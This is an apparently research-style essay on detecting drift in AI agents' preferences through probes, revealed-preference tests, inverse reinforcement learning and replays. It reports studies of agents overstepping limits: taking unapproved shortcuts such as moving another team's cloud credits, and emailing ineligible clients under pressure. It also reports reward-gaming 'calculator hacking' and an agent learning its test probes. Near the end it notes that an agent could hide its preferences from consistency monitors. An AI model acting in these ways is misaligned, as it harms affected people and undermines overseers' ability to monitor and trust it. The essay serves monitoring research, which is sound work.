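GPT-4o sometimes picks option A regardless of which outcome it is. When Mazeika and colleagues offered it $3,000 or a car, it answered A in both orders. It consistently chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They conclude that the model expresses indifference by always picking A, because averaging the two orders, which counts such cases as 50–50, made their fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

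Averaging the two orders removes the position bias but can also hide drift. If GPT-4o came to value the car somewhat more, its averaged answer at $3,000 could stay at exactly 50%. Suppose the first position adds 4 to an option's log-odds. At a true gap of 0, the system picks the first option 98% of the time in both orders, and each answer carries only 0.018 of information, compared with 0.25 without the bias. At a true gap of 4, the system picks each option half the time in one of the orders, and the average information per answer is seven times as high. The operator of such a system should therefore place probes where one of the orders gives a nearly even choice. In the car example, these would be at one amount between $1,000 and $3,000 and another between $3,000 and $10,000.

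It also helps to store the results for the two orders separately. Let p₁ be the share of answers that choose x when it comes first, and p₂ the share when it comes second. Huang's method then gives

preference = p₁ + p₂ − 1 and position effect = p₁ − p₂.

If the shares are 95% and 45%, the preference for x is 0.40 and the position effect is 0.50. If an update changed only the position effect, an operator who always used the same order could mistake the change for preference drift.

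The wording and order of the answer options can also bias responses to yes-or-no questions. Huang asked models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. He also varied which answer came first and replaced the words "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias, −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of this, −0.70 came from an aversion to the word "yes" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last.

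GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning seemed nearly unbiased at −0.08. With neutral labels, however, it had a bias of 0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the question, whether the question was about approving or opposing. Asking a model to reason changed these effects but did not remove them. A change in default reasoning effort, like Claude Code's in March 2026, could therefore alter the answers to poorly balanced probes. Huang also documents behaviour that drifted while the recorded model identifier stayed the same, so operators should save each test's date and settings along with the model's name.

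### Wording and refusals

Small changes in wording matter less than changes in meaning. Jee and Shaw asked four of their models which film they preferred, which they liked more and which was closer to their taste. The average rank correlations between these versions were 0.84 to 0.88, about as high as those between repeated runs of the same question. When Jee and Shaw asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, the correlation with the other versions fell to about 0.3. This doesn't mean that the models' preferences are unstable, because the recommendation prompt asks about other people's tastes. However, an operator who revises a probe halfway through the year, even to improve it, may end up measuring something else.

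Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors and changed the labels, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated. This suggests that the overall ranking is stable, but the correlation can stay high even when a single item changes a lot. If 500 utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and one of them falls by 3, the correlation between the old and new utilities is still about 0.99. An operator worried about a particular preference should track that item's utility rather than rely on the overall correlation.

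Leaving out refusals can distort the results. Suppose an agent chooses option x in 60 of 100 answers, and later refuses to answer in 30 of those 60 cases. The share of x among the remaining answers falls to 43%, though the agent never switched to the other option.

Something similar could have happened in Huang's study. In one part, models stated their decisions in free text and two other models classified the answers. The Claude-family classifier refused to process 294 answers about two veterinary dilemmas. The GPT-family classifier classified 291 of these as favouring the same side and found no clear decision in the other three. Excluding the 294 answers would therefore have removed answers almost entirely from one side. Huang recorded refusals separately and kept the two dilemmas out of the main analysis. An operator should also track the refusal rate for each probe, because a rise in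 refusals is itself a change in behaviour.

### Probes that enter training data

A probe is useful for tracking preferences only if nobody trains the system on its answer. Such training could happen by accident if the questions are public, or if a provider trains on its customers' traffic. Mazeika and colleagues show how strongly it can affect the results, although their aim was to correct a model's values. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 choice questions, with the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly as the target. On 2,550 held-out questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

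The held-back questions paired outcomes from the same pool of 373, so new pairings of published outcomes would give the operator little protection. New outcomes are safer, but they have no baseline. One solution is to write a reserve set at the start, measure it once in January and leave it unused until results on the regular probes appear to have drifted. If those results have changed but results on the reserve have not, the agent has probably learned the test. The reserve is not completely secret unless the operator runs the model on its own machines, because a hosting provider also receives the questions in January.

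## Inferring changed preferences from ordinary decisions

A log of ordinary work avoids some of the problems with probes. There is no test for the agent to learn the answers to, and the choices are ones it made on the job. But the operator doesn't control which options the agent faces or what they cost, so the log has to record the options available at each decision and their costs as the agent understood them, along with the choice. If the agent expected a ten-minute wait and got twenty, only the ten minutes could have influenced its choice.

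### Choices that no stable utility explains

Suppose the operator gives the coding agent nine hours of machine time a day to divide between checking old code and writing new code. In January, a unit of checking takes two hours and a unit of new code takes one, so the hours per unit are (2, 1). The agent does four units of checking and one of new code, written (4, 1), which uses all nine hours. By June, faster test machines and a slower build system have reversed the hours per unit to (1, 2). The agent now chooses (1, 4), which again uses nine hours.

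In January, the June bundle would have taken only six hours, leaving the agent three to spare. If more of either good is better, choosing (4, 1) instead implies that the agent valued it more. In June, the January bundle would also have taken six hours, so the June choice implies the opposite. No stable utility function explains both choices, even though the agent stayed within its time budget and broke no rule. The change in how long each task took doesn't explain the shift either, because the agent cut back on checking after checking had become faster.

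To apply this reasoning to a longer record, let p(t) be the prices in period t and x(t) the bundle that the agent chose. Then

a(t, s) = p(t) · x(s) − p(t) · x(t)

is the extra amount that the bundle from period s would have cost in period t. If a(t, s) is zero or negative, the agent could have afforded x(s) when it chose x(t). The consistency condition, called the generalised axiom of revealed preference or GARP, applies to every chain of periods, here numbered 1 to k:

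if a(1, 2) ≤ 0, a(2, 3) ≤ 0, …, a(k−1, k) ≤ 0, then a(k, 1) ≥ 0.

In words, if the agent chose the first bundle over the second, the second over the third, and so on to the last, then the first bundle must not have been strictly cheaper than the last when the agent chose the last. In the example, a(1, 2) and a(2, 1) are both −3, so the record fails this condition. Checking pairs is not enough, because three choices can form a cycle even when every pair is consistent.

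The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this condition is exactly what a stable utility requires. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, uses the theorem to work out from a radar's behaviour whether it is optimising something. According to Afriat's theorem, the following statements are equivalent:

- Some utility function that increases with every good makes each chosen bundle the best one within its budget.
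- The record satisfies GARP.
- There are numbers u(t), and positive numbers λ(t), such that u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) · a(t, s) for every pair of periods.

u(t) is the utility of the bundle chosen in period t, and λ(t) is roughly the value of one more hour of budget in that period. For the example, the inequalities are u(2) ≤ u(1) − 3λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) − 3λ(2). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3[λ(1) + λ(2)], which is impossible because both λs are positive.

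The theorem requires utility to increase with every good because a function that rated all bundles equally would be consistent with any record. It doesn't assume a particular formula for utility. It is also easy to apply, since the standard algorithm takes steps proportional to the cube of the number of periods, about 50 million for a year of daily totals. Krishnamurthy also gives a version for several limits, which would suit an agent with both a time limit and a token limit.

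### What the consistency test misses

If prices and budget stay the same, the test can't detect any change. Suppose prices had remained at (2, 1) and the agent had moved from (4, 1) to (1, 7). Both bundles take nine hours at those prices, so each a(t, s) is zero. The record passes because an agent indifferent between the two could have chosen either. The checking agent's fall from 88% to 73% at a constant ten-minute wait would pass for the same reason.

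Even when prices vary, a change in preferences has to be large to be detected. In the example, the two budget lines cross at (3, 3), so the record fails only if the agent does more than three units of checking at January's prices and fewer than three at June's. Three units take up two thirds of the budget in January and one third in June. If the agent cut its checking from 65% of its time in January to 10% in June, its record would therefore still pass. Smaller changes become detectable when the budget lines cross close to the agent's usual choice, but in ordinary work nobody arranges the prices to make that happen.

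The theorem also assumes exact data, whereas logs contain errors and language models choose partly at random. Krishnamurthy handles errors by finding the smallest allowance T that makes the inequalities solvable:

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) · [a(t, s) + T].

The operator then simulates the noise many times, each time recording the largest error it causes in any of the comparisons. If noise alone would rarely produce an error as large as T, the operator concludes that the agent was not maximising a stable utility.

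In the example, T is 3. If each recorded quantity has an independent error with a standard deviation of one unit, noise would produce an error of 3 or more about 34% of the time, so the test would not reject a stable utility. With a standard deviation of half a unit, the probability falls to about 6%. The agent's priorities reverse completely in this example, yet detecting the change still requires fairly accurate records. Averaging over many days would help if prices stayed the same on those days.

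An erratic agent also contradicts itself, so a failed test doesn't necessarily mean that preferences have drifted. Economists use indices to measure how far a record falls short of consistency. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of the observations that pass together, which here is one half, but it is impractical to compute for long records. The Afriat index relaxes the comparisons, counting a bundle as passed up only if it cost less than some fraction of what the agent spent. In the example, the record passes once that fraction is lowered to two thirds. An operator could calculate such an index for January and June separately, then for both together. If each month is nearly consistent but the combined record isn't, preferences have probably changed. If each month is inconsistent on its own, the agent may just be erratic.

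### Dating a sudden change

Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, turned the consistency condition into a test for a change at an unknown time τ. They assume that the agent maximises

u(x) = v(x) before τ, and u(x) = v(x) + α · x from τ onwards.

Here v is the original utility function, whose form the operator doesn't need to know, and α lists the extra value that each unit of each good has gained. For each possible τ, a program looks for numbers v(t), positive numbers λ(t) and a list α that satisfy

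v(s) ≤ v(t) + λ(t) · a(t, s) for t before τ,

v(s) ≤ v(t) + λ(t) · a(t, s) − α · [x(s) − x(t)] for t from τ onwards,

αᵢ ≤ λ(t) · pᵢ(t) for each good i and every t from τ onwards.

The first line is Afriat's condition. The second subtracts the extra value α, because the later choices reflect both v and α and the program is meant to recover only v. This has the same effect as lowering the price of each good i by αᵢ / λ(t) after the change. The third line prevents these imaginary discounts from exceeding the price.

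Many values of α may work, so Aprem and Krishnamurthy take the one with the smallest sum of squares as a measure of severity. For the coding agent, with the change in June, the first two lines add up to

α(new work) − α(checking) ≥ λ(January) + λ(June).

The third line limits α(new work) to 2λ(June), since new work takes two hours in June. If λ(January) is set to 1, the smallest solution is α = (0, 2) with λ(June) = 1. The imaginary discount on new work is then two hours, the full time it takes. So the mildest change that explains the June choice is equivalent to new work taking no time.

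This measure depends on the first value of λ, which is arbitrary. Doubling that value doubles α, so an operator can compare the severity of two changes only if both calculations use the same unit. The model also allows the value of a good to rise but not to fall, so an agent that had come to value checking less would appear to value new work more.

With noisy data, the inequalities may have no solution for any τ. For each possible date, the program then finds the smallest allowance that makes them solvable, and it chooses the date that needs the least. It returns a date even if nothing has changed. The accompanying significance test doesn't prevent that, because it checks whether the record fits a model with one change, and a stable agent fits that model too. An operator should therefore first show that a stable utility doesn't explain the record.

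Aprem and Krishnamurthy compared their method with CUSUM, a standard test that accumulates evidence for a shift, in 1,000 simulations with a sudden change in period 26. They gave CUSUM the exact utility functions from before and after the change, but gave their own method neither. They judge their method's performance comparable given this disadvantage. The comparison is relevant to monitoring an AI agent because the operator won't know the agent's utility function either, but the simulations cover only one utility function and one size of change.

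The real example is a fantasy market that Yahoo and O'Reilly Media started in 2005, in which players traded shares in competing technologies. The record for two wireless technologies, WiFi and WiMAX, failed the test for a stable utility over April 1 to 29. The record for April 1 to 17 passed, and the full record fitted a model with a change on April 18. The smallest α was (0, 5.9), so all the added value went to WiMAX. Intel's announcement of a WiMAX chip had been reported the day before the change.

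The match is striking, but the data only loosely fit the theory. The "prices" were the numbers of Yahoo searches for each technology, and the "quantities" were the average share prices. Players didn't pay for shares with searches, and no fixed budget limited the total. The news had also changed what players knew, which gave them a good reason to revise their valuations, and the method can't distinguish such a revision from a change in taste. For the coding agent, this would be the difference between learning that a module is safe and giving less weight to safety.

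The study also used 15 months of data on 7,605 YouTube videos to test whether views were consistent with a stable utility, but it did not look for a change in that data. Its method for handling so many quantities is useful for a monitor. The method, random projection, replaces the original numbers with a smaller set of random sums and differences. This halved the computation while approximately preserving the costs that the test compares.

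The method assumes a single sudden change, which seriously limits its use for detecting preference drift. When the coding agent's cost weight rises by 0.02 every month, no date separates an old utility from a new one. The program would still return a date, and an operator might waste time looking for an event on that day. Aprem and Krishnamurthy leave multiple change points to future work.

### Following weights that move gradually

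*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses an agent's behaviour to infer the reward it appears to pursue. Most versions assume that this reward stays fixed, but *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) lets it change with every decision. In a contextual bandit, the agent repeatedly sees some features of each option, picks an option and gets feedback, and its choice doesn't affect which options come next. The choice probabilities follow the same formula as for the shopping agents, with each option's utility equal to k · ρ · x, where x lists the option's features, ρ lists the weight on each feature and k sets how consistently the agent picks the best option.

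In the version best suited to drift, the weights at each decision vary randomly around an average β(t), which moves in small random steps. The observer sets the typical size of these steps in advance. The program starts with a guess at the weights and draws a smooth path for β that fits them. It then redraws the weights for each decision, favouring values that make the actual choice more likely. Repeating these two steps produces a set of plausible paths, and a wider spread among them means a more uncertain result.

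Hüyük and colleagues applied this to the allocation of donor livers in the United States, using records of patients who registered for a transplant between 1995 and 2020. They treated each waiting patient as an option with eight features, such as age and blood test results. In 2000, INR, a measure of blood clotting, was the least important feature. The importance of INR and creatinine, a measure of kidney function, then rose over the decade, fell towards its end and rose again from 2015.

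These changes fit the history of the official rules, which the program was never given. In 2002, the authorities introduced a severity score that gives INR and creatinine the most weight. Exceptions to the score later became more common, and in 2015 the authorities capped them. The result for bilirubin fits less well, because bilirubin is also part of the score but its importance didn't increase until 2008. The team suggests medical reasons for the delay and treats it as something to investigate.

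The team measured each feature's importance as its share of the total weight, so that share can fall because other weights have grown. The team does not claim to identify anyone's real intentions, only how the decision-makers effectively behaved.

The true weights behind the real decisions are unknown, so the team also simulated agents with known weights choosing among real patients. The table shows the average error in the estimated weights for three of these agents.

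| Method | Weights fixed | Weights change suddenly | Weights change gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume equal weights, fit nothing | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| One fit to the whole record | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Separate fits to 5 equal periods | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Separate fits to 10 equal periods | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| A separate fit to every decision | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| Separate fits to 5 periods, split at detected changes | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
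| Smooth path | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Fitting each period separately and comparing the results did badly. When the weights changed gradually, this method was less accurate than fitting nothing or assuming that nothing had changed, because each period contained too few decisions for a good estimate. When the weights were fixed, all the differences between the periods' estimates were errors, which an operator could have mistaken for drift. The smooth path did better because it uses neighbouring decisions to estimate each point. An operator with thousands of decisions a month would get more precise separate fits, but would face the same problem after splitting the log by task or customer.

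### Lag and noise

A tracker with a *constant step size* is a simpler way to follow a changing quantity. Each new measurement moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = old estimate + μ · (new measurement − old estimate).

The step size μ lies between 0 and 1. If it shrank over time, as it does in many learning algorithms, the tracker would eventually stop responding. A constant μ keeps the estimate following the quantity, and a larger μ reduces lag but increases noise. When the quantity changes at a steady rate, the estimate settles (1 − μ) / μ periods behind it. If the measurements have a standard error of s, the estimate has a standard error of s · √[μ / (2 − μ)].

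Suppose the coding agent's cost weight rises by 0.005 a week, or about 0.02 a month, and the operator can measure it each week with a standard error of 0.03.

| Step size | Lag | Error from lag | Error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None | 0 | 0.030 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 weeks | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | 4 weeks | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 9 weeks | 0.045 | 0.007 |

A step size of about 0.4 gives the smallest combined error here. A smaller one may still be better for deciding whether there is a trend, because under steady drift the lag stays constant and the estimate rises at the right rate. But with a smaller step size, the operator learns of the drift several weeks later.

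Krishnamurthy analyses a constant-step algorithm that estimates a whole reward function while the reward switches at random times. The algorithm can treat the reward as nearly constant if it switches much more slowly than the algorithm adapts, but recovers only an average of the different rewards if it switches much faster. The algorithm can't work from the agent's actions alone because it uses noisy gradients, which show how the reward would change if the agent adjusted its strategy slightly. An agent that is still learning may produce these gradients, but a deployed agent's log doesn't contain them.

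The same trade-off appears in Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, who do work from actions. They group B consecutive runs of an agent and estimate a single policy, meaning the probability of each action in each situation, from the whole group. They prove that, with high probability, the squared error relative to the policy in the first run is at most

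4γ(B − 1)ε / (1 − γ) + 4 ln(N/δ) / (B · T) + 2ε²(B − 1)².

Here ε is the most the policy can change between consecutive runs, T is the number of decisions in a run, N is the number of policies under consideration, γ is how much the agent values the next step relative to the current one, and δ sets the confidence level. The middle term is sampling noise, which shrinks as the group grows. The other two terms come from mixing different policies and grow with the group.

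The bound shows how the two kinds of error depend on the group size, but it is too loose to use for choosing that size. With γ = 0.9 and a change of 0.01 between runs, the first term exceeds 1 for a group of four, although the true error can't be greater than 1. The next step in their method recovers the reward from the differences between successive policies, and it relies on the agent learning by gradient updates at a known rate. The coding agent's preferences may shift because of its memory or instructions, so this step would not apply.

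### Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

Even a perfect record of choices rarely identifies a single set of preferences. For example, the coding agent ran the full check on 73% of edits in June, which fits either a doubled cost weight or a lower value for the full check. The operator can tell these apart if the log also contains edits with a twenty-minute wait, because a doubled cost weight would lead to full checks on 27% of those edits, and a lower value would lead to full checks on 50%.

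That works only if the length of the wait is unrelated to the value of the check. A change to a central module may both take longer to test and be more important to test. The agent would then check often when waits are long, and a model fitted without accounting for differences between edits could wrongly suggest that waiting barely affects the agent's decisions.

A deeper ambiguity arises when a choice affects what happens later. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that choose with logistic probabilities while taking future rewards into account. For such agents, infinitely many reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour. All of them have the form

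r(t, s, a) = ln π(t, a | s) − γ · E[ν(t+1, s′)] + ν(t, s).

Here π is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s at time t, and E is the average over the situations s′ that might follow. The function ν gives the value of being in each situation. An observer can choose any ν that is zero at the end, and each choice gives a different reward with the same behaviour.

Suppose the coding agent does a full check 80% of the time and a short test otherwise, with γ = 1. If the situations after the two have equal value, the full check itself must be worth ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 more than the short test. But the agent would behave the same way if the full check had no extra value of its own and having well-checked code later were worth 1.39 more. So we can't tell from the log whether the agent values checking itself or its later benefit.

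If the test suite became so unreliable that full checks no longer improved the code, the first agent would still do them 80% of the time, while the second would drop to 50%. The second agent would also drop to 50% on the last edit of a project, when there was no later work to benefit. Its behaviour would change although its reward had not. Conversely, an observer who lets ν vary over time can infer a changing reward for an agent whose behaviour never changes. Drift that a monitor reports in an inferred reward may therefore result only from the monitor's choice of ν.

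Researchers need extra assumptions to get a single answer. The bandit model assumes that a choice has no effect on later situations. The average of ν is then the same for every action, and the differences between rewards follow directly from the choice probabilities. The assumption is reasonable if the coding agent takes unrelated jobs from a queue, but within a long job, skipping a check can affect everything that follows.

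Shehab and colleagues examine two other assumptions. One is that the reward changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record and extends each period for as long as one constant reward can explain it. They prove that this finds the smallest number of changes. The assumption suits an agent that receives occasional updates. If the reward drifted slowly, the algorithm would report many small steps or, if it allowed for some error, a few large ones on misleading dates.

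The other assumption is that a few fixed features explain the reward at all times and only their weights change. This is closer to the choice model in which an option's value and waiting time stay the same while the cost weight rises. Neither assumption comes from the data, so two operators with the same log could assume different things and reach different conclusions about what drifted. Operators reporting drift should therefore state their assumptions.

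### Applying these methods to language-model agents

These studies cover radar, web searches, video views, organ allocation and small simulated worlds, but not agents built on language models. The closest example is the shopping experiment by Allouah and colleagues. It randomised the prices, so it shows that cost weights can be measured, but not that an ordinary log is enough to measure them.

An agent might also choose in ways that hide its preferences. Krishnamurthy designs a radar that deliberately gives up a little performance so that its choices only just satisfy Afriat's inequalities, which makes its utility hard to reconstruct. A language-model agent wouldn't necessarily do this, but if one did, a monitor that relies on consistency tests would have no protection against it.

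The more immediate problem is that the costs in a log are correlated with the difficulty of the work, which an operator can fix by randomizing some of the costs. Suppose the coding agent makes 10,000 decisions a month about whether to do a full check, and the operator sends a random tenth of the edits to slower machines, where the extra wait is twenty minutes instead of ten. If the agent knows the wait before it chooses, fitting the choice model to both groups gives a cost weight of 0.10 for January, with a standard error of about 0.008. By March, the weight has risen to 0.14, and the increase is nearly four times the standard error of the difference between the two months. The operator would have good evidence of drift without questioning the agent, though some checks would take longer.

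## Telling a changed system from changed incentives

An operator with good evidence that an agent now checks its work less often still has to decide what to fix. If checks have become slower, the operator can add test machines or reviewers, and going back to an older model would do little. If the agent now gives more weight to time, faster checks may get it to check more often, but it will still skip other slow precautions.

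Anthropic fixed the Claude Code problems by repairing the product rather than replacing the model. It restored the old effort setting on April 7, corrected the memory bug on April 10 and removed the length limit on April 20. Customers who used the same models directly, without Claude Code, had none of these problems, which helped to rule out the models as the cause.

Incentives alone can change behaviour a great deal. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which agents in simulated markets colluded far more or less when the incentives changed, and agents that shared a renewable resource acted differently once it became scarce.

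### The costs an agent meets

To separate the two explanations, the operator can log each option cost as follows.

| Option cost | How it can change | What to log at each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval | Reviewers fall behind, or more actions need approval | The wait the agent expected, the time of the request and the time of the answer |
| Token budget | The operator lowers the limit, or the same work uses more tokens | Tokens left before the choice, and tokens used at each step |
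| Failed tools | A service goes down or returns errors | Every call, with its inputs, result, duration and retries |
| Penalties | The operator changes their size or enforcement | The exact wording in the agent's context, and each penalty that followed |
| User ratings | Users change, or their ratings begin to reach the agent | Each rating, and when it entered the agent's memory, instructions or training |

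One fault can affect several of these rows. The Claude Code bug that discarded earlier reasoning also prevented the service from reusing stored text, which would have been cheaper. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. The bug made the agent both less able and more expensive, and a log of task success alone would not have shown the added expense.

When tools fail, it helps to have a record of attempts as well as outcomes. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team without finance approval. The software logged separately whether the agent tried the official procedure and whether that procedure worked. A review of the transcripts confirmed 83 shortcuts, and in 74 of them the agent had tried the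 official procedure first. If the log had recorded only the shortcuts, these agents would have appeared to prefer breaking the rules.

A penalty recorded in the log may also have no effect on the agent. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or decline difficult questions. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points and declining scored zero. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The researchers told the models the penalty and raised it from 0.1 to 100, but the models kept answering almost every question. On the hardest set of questions, at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 nano reported an average confidence of 51%, and its choices matched the rule only 19% of the time.

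In the choice model, these models had a cost weight near zero for stated penalties. If an operator doubled such a penalty in the same month an agent's behaviour shifted, the increase would be an unlikely cause. The result covers questions with verifiable answers and penalties that existed only in the prompt, so it may not hold for an agent that runs out of money or time partway through a job. Similarly, user ratings can't influence an agent until something passes them on to it.

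### Replaying the present system under the old conditions

Consider a support agent that can check a customer's order history before it issues a refund, or issue the refund at once. Its operator permits both. The utility gap in favour of checking is

g = 3 − weight × minutes.

In January, the cost weight is 0.5 per minute and the check takes 2 minutes, so the gap is 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 and the agent checks 88% of the time. By June, the rate has fallen to 73%, which corresponds to a gap of 1. Either a longer check or a higher cost weight could produce this rate, since the gap is 1 if the check now takes 4 minutes (3 − 0.5 × 4) and also if the weight has doubled (3 − 1.0 × 2).

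To tell whether the wait or the weight has changed, the operator gives the June system a set of refund requests saved in January, with the wait set back to 2 minutes, and records its choices without letting it pay anyone. The agent will go back to checking 88% of the time if only the wait has changed, but will still check 73% of the time if the weight has changed. With 400 replayed requests, chance would typically move either figure by about two points, so the operator could easily tell the two results apart.

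OpenAI has run a large-scale version of this test by replaying past conversations with a new model. The earlier part of each conversation stays fixed, so a different result comes from the new model or from flaws in the reconstruction.

Williams and colleagues found that such flaws can be large. For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of what they call calculator hacking, a way of gaming the system's reward. The rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To locate the error, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the result with its live behaviour. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference had to come from the rebuilt environment, such as tools that behaved differently. The environment was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about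 2.5.

An operator can run the same test before trusting a replay of January's conditions. Suppose the support agent checks 73% of live requests in June, but 80% when the operator replays those requests under June's conditions. The replay by itself then adds about 0.4 to the gap, so a result of 80% under January's conditions would not show that the agent had partly recovered.

### When both have changed

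In practice, the wait and the weight may both have doubled. The operator can then replay the old and the new system under the old and the new conditions:

| | Old conditions (2 minutes) | New conditions (4 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Old system (weight 0.5) | 88% (gap 2) | 73% (gap 1) |
| New system (weight 1.0) | 73% (gap 1) | 27% (gap −1) |

Write g(old, new) for the gap of the old system under the new conditions, and so on. Then

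effect of the surroundings = g(old, new) − g(old, old) = −1,

effect of the system = g(new, old) − g(old, old) = −1,

interaction = g(new, new) − g(new, old) − g(old, new) + g(old, old) = −1.

The gap has fallen by 3, but each change alone accounts for only 1. The remaining 1 comes from the two changes combined, because the 0.5 increase in the weight also applies to the two extra minutes. There is no single correct way to divide it between the system and its surroundings. If the operator starts from January and changes the wait first, the wait seems responsible for 1 and the system for 2. Changing the system first reverses these figures.

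The operator can use the table to choose a remedy without working out how much of the drop each change caused. Restoring either the old system or the old wait would raise the rate from 27% to 73%, and restoring both would raise it to 88%. The easier repair would therefore reverse most of the drop, although it would leave the other change in place. With 400 replays in each cell, the interaction has a standard error of about 0.25, so the operator could detect an interaction of this size.

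Two changes can appear to interact when measured in percentages, even if their effects on the gap simply add. Suppose that the wait doubles and the value of checking falls from 3 to 2, while the weight stays at 0.5. Each change alone reduces the gap by 1 and the rate by 15 points. Together they reduce the gap by 2, but the rate falls to 50%, a drop of 38 points rather than the 30 that adding the separate drops would give. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, prefer log-odds for a related reason: a rise from 1% to 5% is a much larger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%.

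Their study at the UK AI Security Institute extends the comparison to many conditions. They varied 12 features of 11 simulated workplaces independently and at random, collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, and fitted

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂))).

Each F is a feature, such as whether a person will review the agent's actions, and each c is its effect in log-odds. The intercept b gives each combination of model and workplace its own starting rate. An operator could fit the same formula to replays and add a term for the system's version. To detect interactions, the operator would also need terms that let each feature's effect differ between versions.

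When Järviniemi and colleagues added irrelevant material to the workplace, Anthropic's models took more unsanctioned actions, Meta's took fewer and Google's took about as many as before. An operator who switches suppliers in the same month as the workload grows therefore can't assume that the new model will respond to the extra material as the old one did.

The shortcut experiment also shows that a failed tool can change behavior when the model stays the same. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested ten models under eight conditions. When they blocked the official procedure, shortcuts rose from 4 of 210 runs to 37 of 210, an elevenfold increase in the odds. Telling the agents that the task was critical made no difference. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts under any condition. In the cloud credits task, it reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished, while GLM-5.1 transferred another team's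 credits. But the blocked condition included only 21 runs per model, so GPT-5.5's shortcut rate under that condition could still be as high as about 13%.

The experiment also tested remedies that did not change the model. In a follow-up, two Gemini models took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs with a blocked procedure. A policy reminder, a clearer limit in the prompt and an approved way to report the blockage each reduced this to 4 of 18. The shortcuts were violations of stated policy rather than choices between permitted options, but the same comparison would work for either.

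### Instructions and data in a simulated firm

A two-by-two replay treats the system as one unit, but an operator can change the model, its instructions and its tools separately. The software that runs the model can also affect its performance. In one test in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), the same model with the same type of tool solved 46.9% of programming tasks at the first attempt when run in one program and 25.2% in another.

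Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, kept the model fixed and varied the instructions. An agent built on deepseek-chat worked for a fictional Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and 415 synthetic contact records, and had to email clients their quarterly results. One version of its standing instructions limited the recipients to existing clients who were classified as professional investors and had consented to marketing. In the main data set, just 14 contacts met all three conditions. The other version said only that the agent "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting".

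Each time the agent reported that it had finished, a simulated manager complained that it had reached too few people. The manager never named an ineligible group or gave permission to relax a condition. Voroshilov recorded whether the agent searched for people outside the permitted group and whether it emailed any of them.

| Instructions | Complaints | Runs with a wider search | Runs with emails outside the group |
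|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | None | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Specific | Three | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Specific | Six | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Vague | Six | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Vague, with four controls | Six | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

In the test with six complaints, the odds of emailing someone outside the group were about 18 times as high with vague instructions. With 15 runs per condition, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to over 100. The abstract reports a larger contrast, 13 runs versus 2, but the 2 comes from the test with three complaints.

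In the worst run, every email looked correct by itself, but the agent emailed 220 people, of whom 206 were outside the permitted group and 131 had no demonstrable consent. (The abstract gives 94% as the share who lacked consent, but that seems to be the share outside the permitted group.)

The firm's records also affected which condition the agent gave up. In the main data set, dropping the investor classification would raise the number of candidates from 14 to 94, and dropping consent would raise it to 140. The agent dropped the classification. In another data set, dropping the classification yielded only 19 candidates while dropping consent still yielded 140, and the agent dropped consent in all 15 runs. Voroshilov concludes that the agent gives up whichever condition adds the most candidates when dropped, and that legal weight plays no part. The main data set doesn't fit that conclusion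 well, because the agent passed up the larger gain there. Its choices fit an agent that gives consent some extra weight better, but drops it when dropping the classification would add too few candidates. On this reading, the agent's preferences were the same in both data sets and only the options differed.

The four controls were a statement of purpose repeated at every turn, a search tool restricted to eligible contacts, a log, and a check before each email. When Voroshilov kept only the log and the check, no ineligible person received an email, but the agent tried to send between 2 and 12 such emails per run. These two controls prevented delivery without changing the agent's inclination to send the emails. An operator who counted only delivered emails would think the problem had gone away, and would be surprised if ineligible people began receiving emails after someone removed the check.

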